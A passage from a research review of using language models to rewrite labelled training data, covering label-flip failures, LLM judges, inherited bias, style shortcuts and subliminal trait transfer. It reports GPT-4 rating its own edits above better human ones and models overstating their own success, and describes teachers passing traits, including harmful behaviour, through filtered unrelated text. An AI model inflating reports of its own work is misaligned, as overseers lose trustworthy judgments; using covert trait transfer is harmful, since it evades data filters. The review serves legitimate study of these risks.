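Unlike pretraining text, most of the datasets in earlier sections have labels, and rewriting an example can make its label wrong. Sexism and hate speech are a good test case because a few words can determine whether a message is harmful.

### Human and automatic edits in 2023

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with edits from three language models. The human edits came from two earlier datasets. In one, crowd workers had made sexist messages non-sexist. In the other, expert annotators had turned hateful messages into harmless ones or harmless messages into hateful ones. Each dataset's creators had already removed invalid edits.

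The three models were ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. Flan-T5 is a small open model that follows instructions. Polyjuice, which is based on GPT-2, makes general edits, such as replacing a word, without aiming for a particular label. Given "I do not like female engineering teachers", ChatGPT wrote "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers". Polyjuice changed *engineering* to *managers*, which left the sentence sexist.

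Sen and colleagues gave every automatic edit the opposite label from the original message without checking it, as a fully automated system would. They then trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested them on messages from other sources. Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, and a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best for sexism. Classifiers trained on ChatGPT's edits alone came fairly close to those trained on human edits, while those trained on edits from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly.

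An audit helped explain the ranking. Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each model for each task, without seeing the originals. ChatGPT had failed to flip the label in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. The failure rates for all three models together were 57% and 70%, so Flan-T5 and Polyjuice must have averaged about 79% on sexism and 84% on hate speech. The audit did not include the human edits, so they have no comparable error rate.

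The number of words changed does not explain the failures. On sexist messages, people changed 2.4 words on average, Flan-T5 changed 2.6, and ChatGPT changed 11.6. People changed about as few words as Flan-T5, but they chose words that mattered to the label.

### Edits that are too weak or too strong

An edit meant to flip a sentence's label fails when it changes too little. Flan-T5 changed a claim that men are "more willing" to take risks than women to "less willing", which is still a generalisation about the sexes. The training set then contains two nearly identical sentences with opposite labels. This is the extreme case of Joshi and He's incomplete edit, because the sexist content appears once with each label and no longer predicts either.

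An edit meant to preserve the label fails in the opposite way, by changing the meaning too much. The premise "Ann sang at the wedding" contradicts the hypothesis "Ann never sings". If a rewriter changes *never* to *rarely* to remove the negation cue, the pair becomes neutral but keeps the label "contradiction".

A reviewer audited 100 of Ravuru and Srivastava's rewrites that were meant to preserve the label, and found that it still fit 45 of 50 NLI rewrites and 49 of 50 rewritten comments from a toxicity dataset. All five NLI failures were borderline, such as *never* becoming *rarely*, and a more lenient reading would accept them. A judge had already approved these rewrites, so the error rate before filtering was probably higher.

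Asking for smaller edits reduces drift but makes it more likely that a label-flipping edit will be too weak. In medicine, weak edits were the more common problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to edit clinical questions so that the answer would change. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. Of the failures, 57% left the answer the same and 26% changed the case too broadly. MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded in over 60% of its attempts, so the other five averaged about 17%.

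### Error rates by task and model

*Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's edits are limited by its own skill at the task. GPT-3.5 classified sentiment with about 93% accuracy, and its edits raised the accuracy of small classifiers by about 11 points. On TACRED, a difficult test of identifying how two things in a sentence are related, GPT-3.5 scored 22%, and its edits lowered the classifiers' scores by 4 points. In one example from another dataset, GPT-3.5 correctly changed a flight that "departs from" an airport to one that "arrives at" it, but recorded the new relation backwards, as if the flight were the airport's destination.

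In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues had 90 people label edits from five open models. The table shows the percentage of edits that failed to change the label, as judged first by people and then by the model that wrote the edits.

| Rewriter | News topic | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 / 40 | 38 / 14 | 0 / 44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16 / 37 | 42 / 14 | 0 / 18 |
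| Qwen2.5-32B | 38 / 27 | 33 / 11 | 0 / 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24 / 40 | 53 / 30 | 0 / 27 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36 / 37 | 58 / 14 | 0 / 16 |

The models labeled their sentiment edits as successful flips far more often than people did. Larger models were not reliably better, but each human figure is based on only 45 edits and could be off by up to 15 points. The zeros for NLI are hard to believe. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the participants, who agreed with each other only moderately. An edit also counted as a success if it changed the label at all, even to one that wasn't intended.

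More recent figures come from classifiers instead of people. In their 2026 iFlip experiments, Wang and colleagues compared a single attempt at each edit with repeated attempts guided by the rewriter's own written feedback. The table gives the percentage of edits that failed to change BERT's answer under each method, single attempts first.

| Rewriter | Film reviews | News topic | NLI premise | NLI hypothesis |
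|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42 → 2 | 69 → 27 | 70 → 36 | 60 → 23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 → 2 | 84 → 27 | 55 → 40 | 48 → 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 → 0 | 58 → 10 | 60 → 43 | 47 → 32 |

Repeated attempts helped in every case, but BERT may have wrongly accepted some of the new edits counted as successes. Training results support this suspicion, since adding OLMo's edited premises to a small SNLI training set lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs from 40.9% to between 37.4% and 40.4%, depending on the feedback.

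A classifier can also reject good edits. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier on the SNLI premises that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had edited and other workers had checked. It marked 41% of them as failures. On hate speech, a classifier marked 13% of human edits, 23% of GPT-4's and 46% of GPT-3.5's as failures. The GPT-3.5 figure is close to the 42% failure rate that Sen and colleagues found when they checked ChatGPT's edits by hand.

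### Why clustered errors do more harm

Suppose a text has probability p of being sexist, and a share r of all labels is wrong at random. The probability that its recorded label is "sexist" is then

(1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p.

If r is below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when p does, so a classifier with enough data would still give the right answer for every text, though random errors make learning slower.

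If all the errors are sexist texts labelled "non-sexist", a text that is sexist with probability p is labelled "sexist" with probability (1 − r)p, where r is the share of sexist texts with the wrong label. This exceeds one half only when p is above 1/(2(1 − r)), so the classifier misses borderline sexism however much data it has.

In Sen and colleagues' sexism data, every edit was labelled non-sexist, so any edit that was still sexist had the wrong label. Edits made up a quarter of the training set. If the two classes were the same size, a 14% failure rate would mean that 7% of the examples labelled non-sexist were wrong, and a 79% rate would mean that 39% were. At the higher rate, about 28% of the sexist texts would be labelled non-sexist (r), and a classifier would call a text sexist only if the probability that it was sexist (p) was above 0.70.

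Label errors can do even more damage when they are concentrated in examples that share a cue. If 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong at random, a word that occurs in 400 examples will appear in about eight mislabeled ones. If all 200 errors are in examples with that word, half of those examples are mislabeled. A rewriter that always changes *never* to *rarely* in contradictions could thus make *rarely* a new shortcut for predicting contradiction.

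Sen and colleagues found signs of such clustering. They measured how much each text helped a trained classifier predict the recorded label, since very low values often indicate a wrong label. Edits meant to remove sexism scored lower when they added a gendered word, probably because some replaced one gendered word with another and left the sexism in place.

### How much a judge can remove

Suppose a rewriter produces 1,000 examples, of which 100 have the wrong label. A judge passes 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, leaving 855 good and 30 bad. The share of wrong labels falls from 10% to 30/885, or 3.4%. In general, if e is the share that is wrong at the start, g the share of good examples that pass and b the share of bad ones that pass, the share wrong afterwards is

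eb / (eb + (1 − e)g).

The starting share matters a great deal. With the 42% error rate of ChatGPT's hate speech edits, the same judge would leave 18.6% wrong.

Real judges vary widely. Nguyen and colleagues gave human edits to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with either the right label or a deliberately wrong one, and asked whether the label fit. Ravuru and Srivastava tested several judges on NLI pairs on which human annotators had often disagreed. The last column applies the formula to each judge's measured pass rates, assuming that 10% of the labels start out wrong. All figures are percentages.

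| Judge and task | Right labels passed | Wrong labels passed | Wrong after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, film reviews | 96.4 | 22.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, film reviews | 92.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, NLI with edited premises | 99.4 | 94.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4, NLI with edited premises | 87.7 | 40.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, disputed NLI pairs | 72.7 | 15.9 | 2.4 |

GPT-3.5 agreed with nearly any NLI label it was shown. It did better when it had to choose one of the three labels itself, picking the right one for 54.9% of the edited premises. It can therefore have chosen the suggested wrong label for at most 45.1%. But checking labels this way would also discard nearly half of the good examples.

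### Judges that repeat each other's mistakes

If a second judge has the same pass rates as the one in the first example and makes its mistakes independently, it passes 812 of the 855 good examples and 9 of the 30 bad ones, leaving 1.1% of the data with wrong labels. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first judge, it passes everything the first judge passed, and 3.4% of the labels are still wrong.

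Most pairs of judges fall between these extremes. If each judge passes a share q of some group of examples, and their decisions within that group have correlation ρ, both pass

q² + ρq(1 − q).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, measured on choices between two answers. This was about the same as between different versions of Gemini (0.40). Between a frontier model and an open-weight one, it was 0.07. If these figures also held for label checks, a second judge would have the following effect:

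| Second judge | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.1% |
| Correlation of 0.07 | 1.3% |
| Correlation of 0.42 | 2.1% |
| Same mistakes | 3.4% |

An open-weight judge is often less accurate, which would cancel some of its advantage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge may not help either, since LLM judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for scoring. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that comparing judges doesn't reveal a consistent error they share, because their verdicts agree.

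The model that writes an edit and the model that judges it can also make the same errors, especially when they are the same model, as in RAZOR. If 10% of a model's edits had wrong labels, and it accepted 90% of those and 95% of the rest, filtering would reduce the share of wrong labels only to 9.5%. Román Jaimes requires two judges to accept each edit, but some of this risk remains because one of the judges is the model that wrote it.

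GPT-4 rated its own edits above human ones in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. It scored how well hate speech edits fit their new label, giving its own an average of 3.65 out of 4 and the human ones 3.04, although the classifier had found more failures among GPT-4's. The researchers also read 14 film reviews for which GPT-4 had scored its own edit above an expert's, and disagreed with it on 12. They suspect that safety training led GPT-4 to give higher scores to its own versions, which left out violent or sexual content.

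In *Truth or Twist?*, the judges whose estimates of the failure rate came closest to people's were usually from a different model family than the model that wrote the edits and had not been trained on the dataset being edited. Judges trained on that dataset did worse, even though they were among the most accurate on its ordinary examples. They may have learned the dataset's shortcuts. DISCO's filter raises the same concern because its teacher was an NLI model. Even the best judges' estimates differed from people's by 22.8 points on average. This comparison covers only overall rates, so a judge could match people's rate and still disagree with them about which edits had failed.

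### Correct examples that a filter discards

In the first filtering example, the judge rejects 115 rewrites, including 45 correct ones. Two independent judges reject 179 between them, including 88 correct ones.

These losses are unlikely to be random. Suppose 700 of 1,000 correct rewrites are easy and 300 are hard, and a strict judge passes 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The share of hard examples falls from 30% to 21%. A second such judge would reduce it to 14% if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's within each group. If both judges tended to make mistakes on the same hard examples, fewer would be lost, but adding the second judge would also help less.

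Many examples of hate speech are hard to label. In *Labels or Input?* (2025), people checked 200 automatically labelled memes, and most disagreements concerned hate that was indirect or depended on context. One meme alluded to the atomic bombings of Japan without expressing hostility towards Japanese people. A filter that removes such cases leaves mostly open insults and plainly harmless messages, so a classifier trained on what remains is given few of the cases that moderators find difficult.

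Sen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier for a classifier to learn than human edits, but classifiers trained on the human edits did better on messages from other sources. The researchers think a classifier learns more from examples of moderate difficulty.

A filter can also let through examples that are correct but trivial. When asked to turn a contradiction into an entailment, some models copied the hypothesis into the premise. GPT-4 gave such pairs perfect scores because the label is right, but a classifier can learn from them only that identical sentences entail each other. In their multilingual study, Wang and colleagues found that copying was the most common of four types of error. A stricter label judge would still accept these pairs, but a check for word overlap would catch them.

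### What a human audit can establish

An audit of a random sample gives an error rate with a known margin. Sen and colleagues found 14 failures in 100 sexism edits, consistent with a true rate of 8% to 22%, and 42 in 100 hate speech edits, consistent with 32% to 52% (both 95% confidence intervals). This is enough to show that ChatGPT failed more often on hate speech. Ravuru and Srivastava found five failures in 50 NLI rewrites, consistent with a true rate of 3% to 22%. An audit that finds no errors in 100 examples shows only that the true rate is probably below 3%.

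Such samples are too small to show whether a second judge is worth having. In the example above, 100 audited rewrites would contain about three errors after one judge and one error after two independent judges, a difference that could easily be chance. In 1,000 rewrites, we would expect 34 and 11 errors, a difference large enough to detect.

A random sample can also miss clustered errors. If a cue occurs in 4% of the rewrites, a sample of 100 contains only about four examples of it. Auditors therefore need separate samples for each class and for each cue the rewriter was supposed to change. They also need a sample of the rejected rewrites to estimate how many good examples the judge rejected.

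The result also depends on the auditors' standard. Ravuru and Srivastava's NLI error rate was 10% under a strict reading and zero under a lenient one. Before discussing their differences, Sen and colleagues' two auditors had agreement scores of 0.67 for sexism and 0.76 for hate speech, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the original annotators used a different standard from the auditors, a rewrite can pass the audit with a label they would have rejected.

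## Biases and style that come from the rewriting model

A check that only tests whether a rewrite fits its label won't catch stereotypes or overused phrases that the rewriting model has added. A model trained on many such rewrites can learn both.

### Training on a model's own text

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term "bias inheritance" for a model picking up or amplifying biases in the LLM-written text it trains on. In their main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote synthetic examples and was then trained on a mixture of these and real data, with synthetic examples making up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the mixture. Llama wrote new examples instead of editing existing ones, so it had more room to add stereotypes than a rewriter usually has.

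The gender experiments used 3,600 biographies of people in six professions, and the model learned to name the profession. The culture experiments used 2,833 survey questions about values, and covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures. The prompts for synthetic text varied in three ways. Contextual prompts describe one person, and contrastive prompts compare two. Explicit prompts state a trait such as gender, and implicit ones give only a name. Single prompts mention one trait, and intersectional ones combine several. A name hints at gender and culture together, so implicit prompts have no single version, which leaves six types:

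| Type of bias | Requested biography |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | a female dentist |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | a 40-year-old woman influenced by Arabic culture |
| Contextual, implicit | a person named João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | the outstanding one of a male and a female dentist at the same clinic |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | the same choice, with ages and cultures added |
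| Contrastive, implicit | the same choice between two named dentists |

None of these prompts asks for a stereotype, so any stereotype comes from the model. A seventh, "neutral" prompt named only the profession.

Li and colleagues then tested the trained models on ten tasks. Three concerned gender: naming a profession, choosing whom to hire and recommending a salary. The other seven concerned culture. Two of these are directly related to bias (detecting bias and detecting abuse), and four are only indirectly related (detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and vulgarity). The last was writing stories.

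### Who gained and who lost

The table shows the main effects of the synthetic text on Llama.

| Task | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a profession | accuracy on men's biographies | accuracy on women's biographies |
| Salary | both sexes, but men more | none, though the gap widened |
| Hiring | Spanish candidates, especially men | Arabic candidates |
| Indirectly related detection | all four cultures, at shares of 10 and 20% | none at those shares |
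| Directly related detection | none | all four cultures, even at small shares |
| Stories | Spanish characters (fewer negative adjectives) | Arabic characters (more of them, at 20 and 50%) |

The effect on biographies went in the same direction for every type of prompt and every share. Li and colleagues plot the changes without giving their exact sizes, but their t-tests indicate that the changes are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001 for each sex). In the hiring test, the model chose among eight named candidates with similar qualifications, 60 times for each profession.

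Contrastive explicit and contextual implicit prompts did the most harm. The published contextual implicit prompt doesn't mention a profession, although the answer to the training question is a profession. If the resulting biographies didn't fit the professions recorded as answers, label noise may explain some of that harm.

The neutral prompt also widened the gaps, and in hiring it widened them most, so the effect does not require gendered prompts. This result also makes it harder to separate bias from other effects of training on synthetic text. The total apparently stayed at 3,600 biographies, so a larger synthetic share also meant fewer real ones. A useful control would be synthetic biographies with equal numbers of men and women and no stereotypes.

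Li and colleagues also repeated the training for several rounds with 50% neutral synthetic text. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and Arabic candidates became steadily rarer. Accuracy on biographies eventually fell for both sexes.

Other models shifted in different directions. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, favoured men as Llama had, and the salary gap generally widened with size. GPT-4o-mini shifted towards women after training on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic. It recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, and hired more women. Li and colleagues suspect that training meant to make models fair caused this shift. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also shifted towards women. Developers therefore have to measure a rewriter's bias rather than assume it follows the usual stereotype.

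The bias of the original data also matters. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Gemma 2 2B wrote three generations of instruction data. Bias moved towards the model's own level, rising by 36% when it started low and falling by 26% when it started high. A rewriter could similarly make a heavily biased dataset fairer and a balanced one less fair. Adding gender-swapped versions of the prompts reduced bias in the trained model's behaviour by 91% on average.

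### Three explanations and three remedies

Li and colleagues attribute bias inheritance to three mismatches. The first is in values. Llama's answers to the survey questions differed from people's, and differed more for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones. The second is in the groups represented. Given the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect. Accuracy still fell on women's biographies, so the cause can't simply be too few women in the added data. The third is in the distribution of the text, since Llama's internal vectors for synthetic and real examples mostly formed separate groups. These causes are plausible, but no experiment changed one while holding the others fixed.

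They tried three remedies:

- A warning before each synthetic example that the text may contain bias.
- Masking, which replaces words such as *Arabic* with a blank marker and gendered pronouns with *they*.
- An extra training loss, (mean φ(real) − mean φ(synthetic))², where φ is the model's internal vector for an example.

All three remedies (the warning, masking and the extra loss) reduced the damage to accuracy on women's biographies. The warning worked best overall and masking worst. The extra loss worked best for hiring and salaries, though with 50% synthetic text, some types of bias still left the model slightly worse off than with no synthetic text. For culture, no remedy helped much with the single explicit prompts, and results on stories were inconsistent. The overall p-values were 0.036 for the warning, 0.049 for masking and 0.022 for the extra loss, which is weak evidence given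 the many combinations of task, type of bias and share of synthetic text.

The extra loss also matches only averages. If half the real texts had the value −1 and half had +1, synthetic texts that all had the value 0 would match their average exactly.

### When the rewriter's style predicts the label

Even rewrites without stereotypes share a recognisable style, and it becomes a shortcut if one class contains more of them. Suppose a dataset has 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments, and a rewriter edits 80% of the toxic ones and 20% of the harmless ones. A classifier could call every rewritten comment toxic and every untouched one harmless. It would get 400 comments right in each class, or 80% overall, without using anything toxic in them. If the rewriter edits a share *a* of one class and *b* of the other, and the classes are equally large, the accuracy of this rule is

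½(1 + |a − b|).

A real classifier will not detect every rewrite. If it flags a share *t* of rewritten texts and a smaller share *f* of untouched ones, the accuracy becomes ½(1 + |a − b|(t − f)). BERT distinguished the human-edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues from the originals with 77.3% accuracy, which corresponds to a *t* − *f* of about 0.55. With that value, style alone would still predict 66% of the labels in the example.

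Several methods create such an imbalance. In RewardExplainer's debiasing data, GPT-4o edits every rejected answer and no preferred one, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. ICD's linear program can also create one. If it adds negation to 200 of the 500 positive sentences in the earlier example, 40% of the positive sentences and none of the negative ones have the rewriter's style, so guessing the label from style is right 70% of the time. Editing 100 sentences from each class instead lowers this accuracy to 50%, the level of chance.

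The rates must still be equal after refusals and filtering. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had language models polish messages from several datasets. Llama 3.1 8B declined to rewrite 7.5% of the comments in a toxicity dataset, almost all of them at the hostile end. If half the comments were toxic and every refusal fell in that half, 15% of the toxic comments would keep their original wording, and any comment left in human phrasing would be toxic. The three Qwen models refused at most 0.1% of the messages, so the size of this problem depends on the rewriter. The rewriter must also use the same style for both classes, or its phrasing will predict the label even if the rates are equal.

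Even if the rewriter edits the same share of each class, such as half, that share of the training data still differs in style from the human text the classifier will be used on. For example, the rewriter might delete most exclamation marks and keep only those in the angriest messages. The classifier may then learn from the rewritten examples that an exclamation mark means anger, and misclassify cheerful messages from real people.

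### Rewriting the test data too

One way to close this gap is to put the test data through the same rewriter. For *Bridging Distribution Gap via Semantic Rewriting with LLMs to Enhance OOD Robustness*, Madine (2024) used a Llama model to rewrite 9,000 Amazon reviews for training, along with test texts from Amazon and three other sources. The prompt asked for neutral, concise and formal sentences without personal anecdotes, so that nobody could tell which dataset a sentence came from. Madine then trained RoBERTa to classify the reviews as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives accuracy in percent. DynaSent consists of sentences chosen because they are hard to classify. The last two rows are for Llama models that classified the original texts without training on the task.

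| Method | Amazon | DynaSent | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original text | 82.6 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 40.2 |
| RoBERTa, rewritten text | 84.9 | 77.0 | 74.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, original text | 74.2 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, original text | 78.6 | 63.6 | 72.1 | 63.7 |

Rewriting raised RoBERTa's accuracy on tweets by 27 points. But Llama 2 70B came within four points of the new score when it classified the original tweets itself, and within about two points on film reviews. Much of the gain may therefore come from Llama's ability to interpret the text rather than from the rewrites' shared style. For example, a rewriter that recognises sarcasm can state the complaint plainly, which makes the sentence easier for RoBERTa to classify. Testing the original RoBERTa on rewritten text would help separate the two explanations, but Madine reports no such test.

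The rewritten datasets became more alike. Their vectors best fitted a single cluster, while the originals had needed several. But similarity alone did not guarantee accurate classification. In another of Madine's methods, Llama rewrote each text to imitate sample Amazon reviews and then classified the result itself. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on tweets fell from 63.7% to 52.9%. The prompt allowed Llama to change details of the text, so it may have changed the sentiment too.

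### What a common style erases

Madine's prompt is designed to remove colloquial language, and it would remove much dialect too. A Glasgow reviewer's "pure dead brilliant" would at best become "excellent", and a rewriter that misinterpreted the phrase might make the review negative. Rare words are at similar risk. Madine did not measure accuracy by dialect or on rare words, so the averages could hide such errors.

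Chen and Chen tested which information remains in a message after a language model polishes it. They asked each model, "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." RoBERTa classifiers trained on human text then scored the original and polished messages. The table shows the percentage of the classifiers' performance that remained after polishing, mostly measured by how well their scores tracked human ratings. Back-translation means translating a message into German and back.

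| Information | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Topic | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Irony | 101 | 101 | 97 |
| Distress | 86 | 101 | 98 |
| Politeness | 67 | 97 | 89 |
| Toxicity | 42 | 94 | 92 |

Llama changed 36% of the tokens, back-translation 21% and Qwen3-14B 10%. Llama also removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. Chen and Chen then retrained the toxicity classifier on Llama's polished text, but this recovered only 39% of the loss because polishing had made mild and hostile comments nearly identical. Rewriting both training and test data would therefore not solve the problem for toxicity, though it can work for sentiment, which polishing left almost intact.

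Rewriting also makes authors sound more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts. The variance of a writing complexity score usually fell, and the statistically significant reductions ranged from 21% to 50%. In one exception, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama corrected only the grammar of the abstracts, though this could be due to chance.

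Classifiers trained on original texts were worse at predicting authors' traits after the texts were rewritten, with average F1 falling by about six points. For age group, F1 fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. For gender, it fell from 0.694 to 0.623, still well above the guessing level of 0.495. GPT-3.5's rewrites also shifted the predictions towards older, male and Democratic authors.

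Methods like CATO try to stop a classifier from recognising the author, so losing such cues is partly the aim. But a single shared style hides authors only partly, and it favours some groups' styles over others. Both studies used fairly old or small rewriters, and neither measured dialect or rare words directly.

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from text that does not mention it, is harder to detect than a stereotype or a missing swear word, which a reader can find by comparing a rewrite with its original. Cloud and colleagues introduced the concept in 2025, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes their experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a filter removed any reference to the trait. After training on the sequences, a "student",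 the same model without the instruction, chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Code and mathematical reasoning also passed on traits, and number sequences passed on harmful behaviour as well as preferences.

Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases, which are closer to debiasing rewrites. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words related to the animal. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Compared with training on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction, this raised the student's preference for the teacher's animal by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 points for eagles. The increases for elephants and wolves were under three points each, and the result for owls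 could be chance. When the sentences insulted dolphins, paraphrases from the teacher instructed to love dolphins still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

The most important condition for transfer is a shared base model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer failed between models that started from different random weights. The reason their theory offers is that when two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs also moves its weights toward the other's, whatever the outputs are about.

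Later work found exceptions, though mostly weak ones. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number sequences and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 35.3 points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, they were 14% and 2.5 points.

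The effect also depends on the training method and the prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues later produced it by training all of Pythia's weights, so LoRA is not essential. Nief and colleagues also found that the training and testing prompts usually had to match for the effect to appear. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen student with its default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The student then named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and in 12.9% without a system prompt.

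None of these studies tested rewrites meant to remove a bias. Many debiasing methods also use different models for rewriting and training, such as GPT-3.5 and BERT in RAZOR, which makes strong transfer less likely. Even when the two are the same model, a rewriter with no added instructions or extra training has no trait that the model being trained lacks. The risk is greatest when a developer gives the rewriter a persona and then trains a copy of the same model on the result. Li and colleagues did this with some of their prompts, for example by telling Llama that it was a person influenced by Spanish culture. But the text Llama wrote could also express the bias openly, so their results can't show whether any of it was passed on subliminally. A direct test would instruct a model to hold gender stereotypes, have it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, train a copy of the model on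 the paraphrases, and measure the copy's gender bias.
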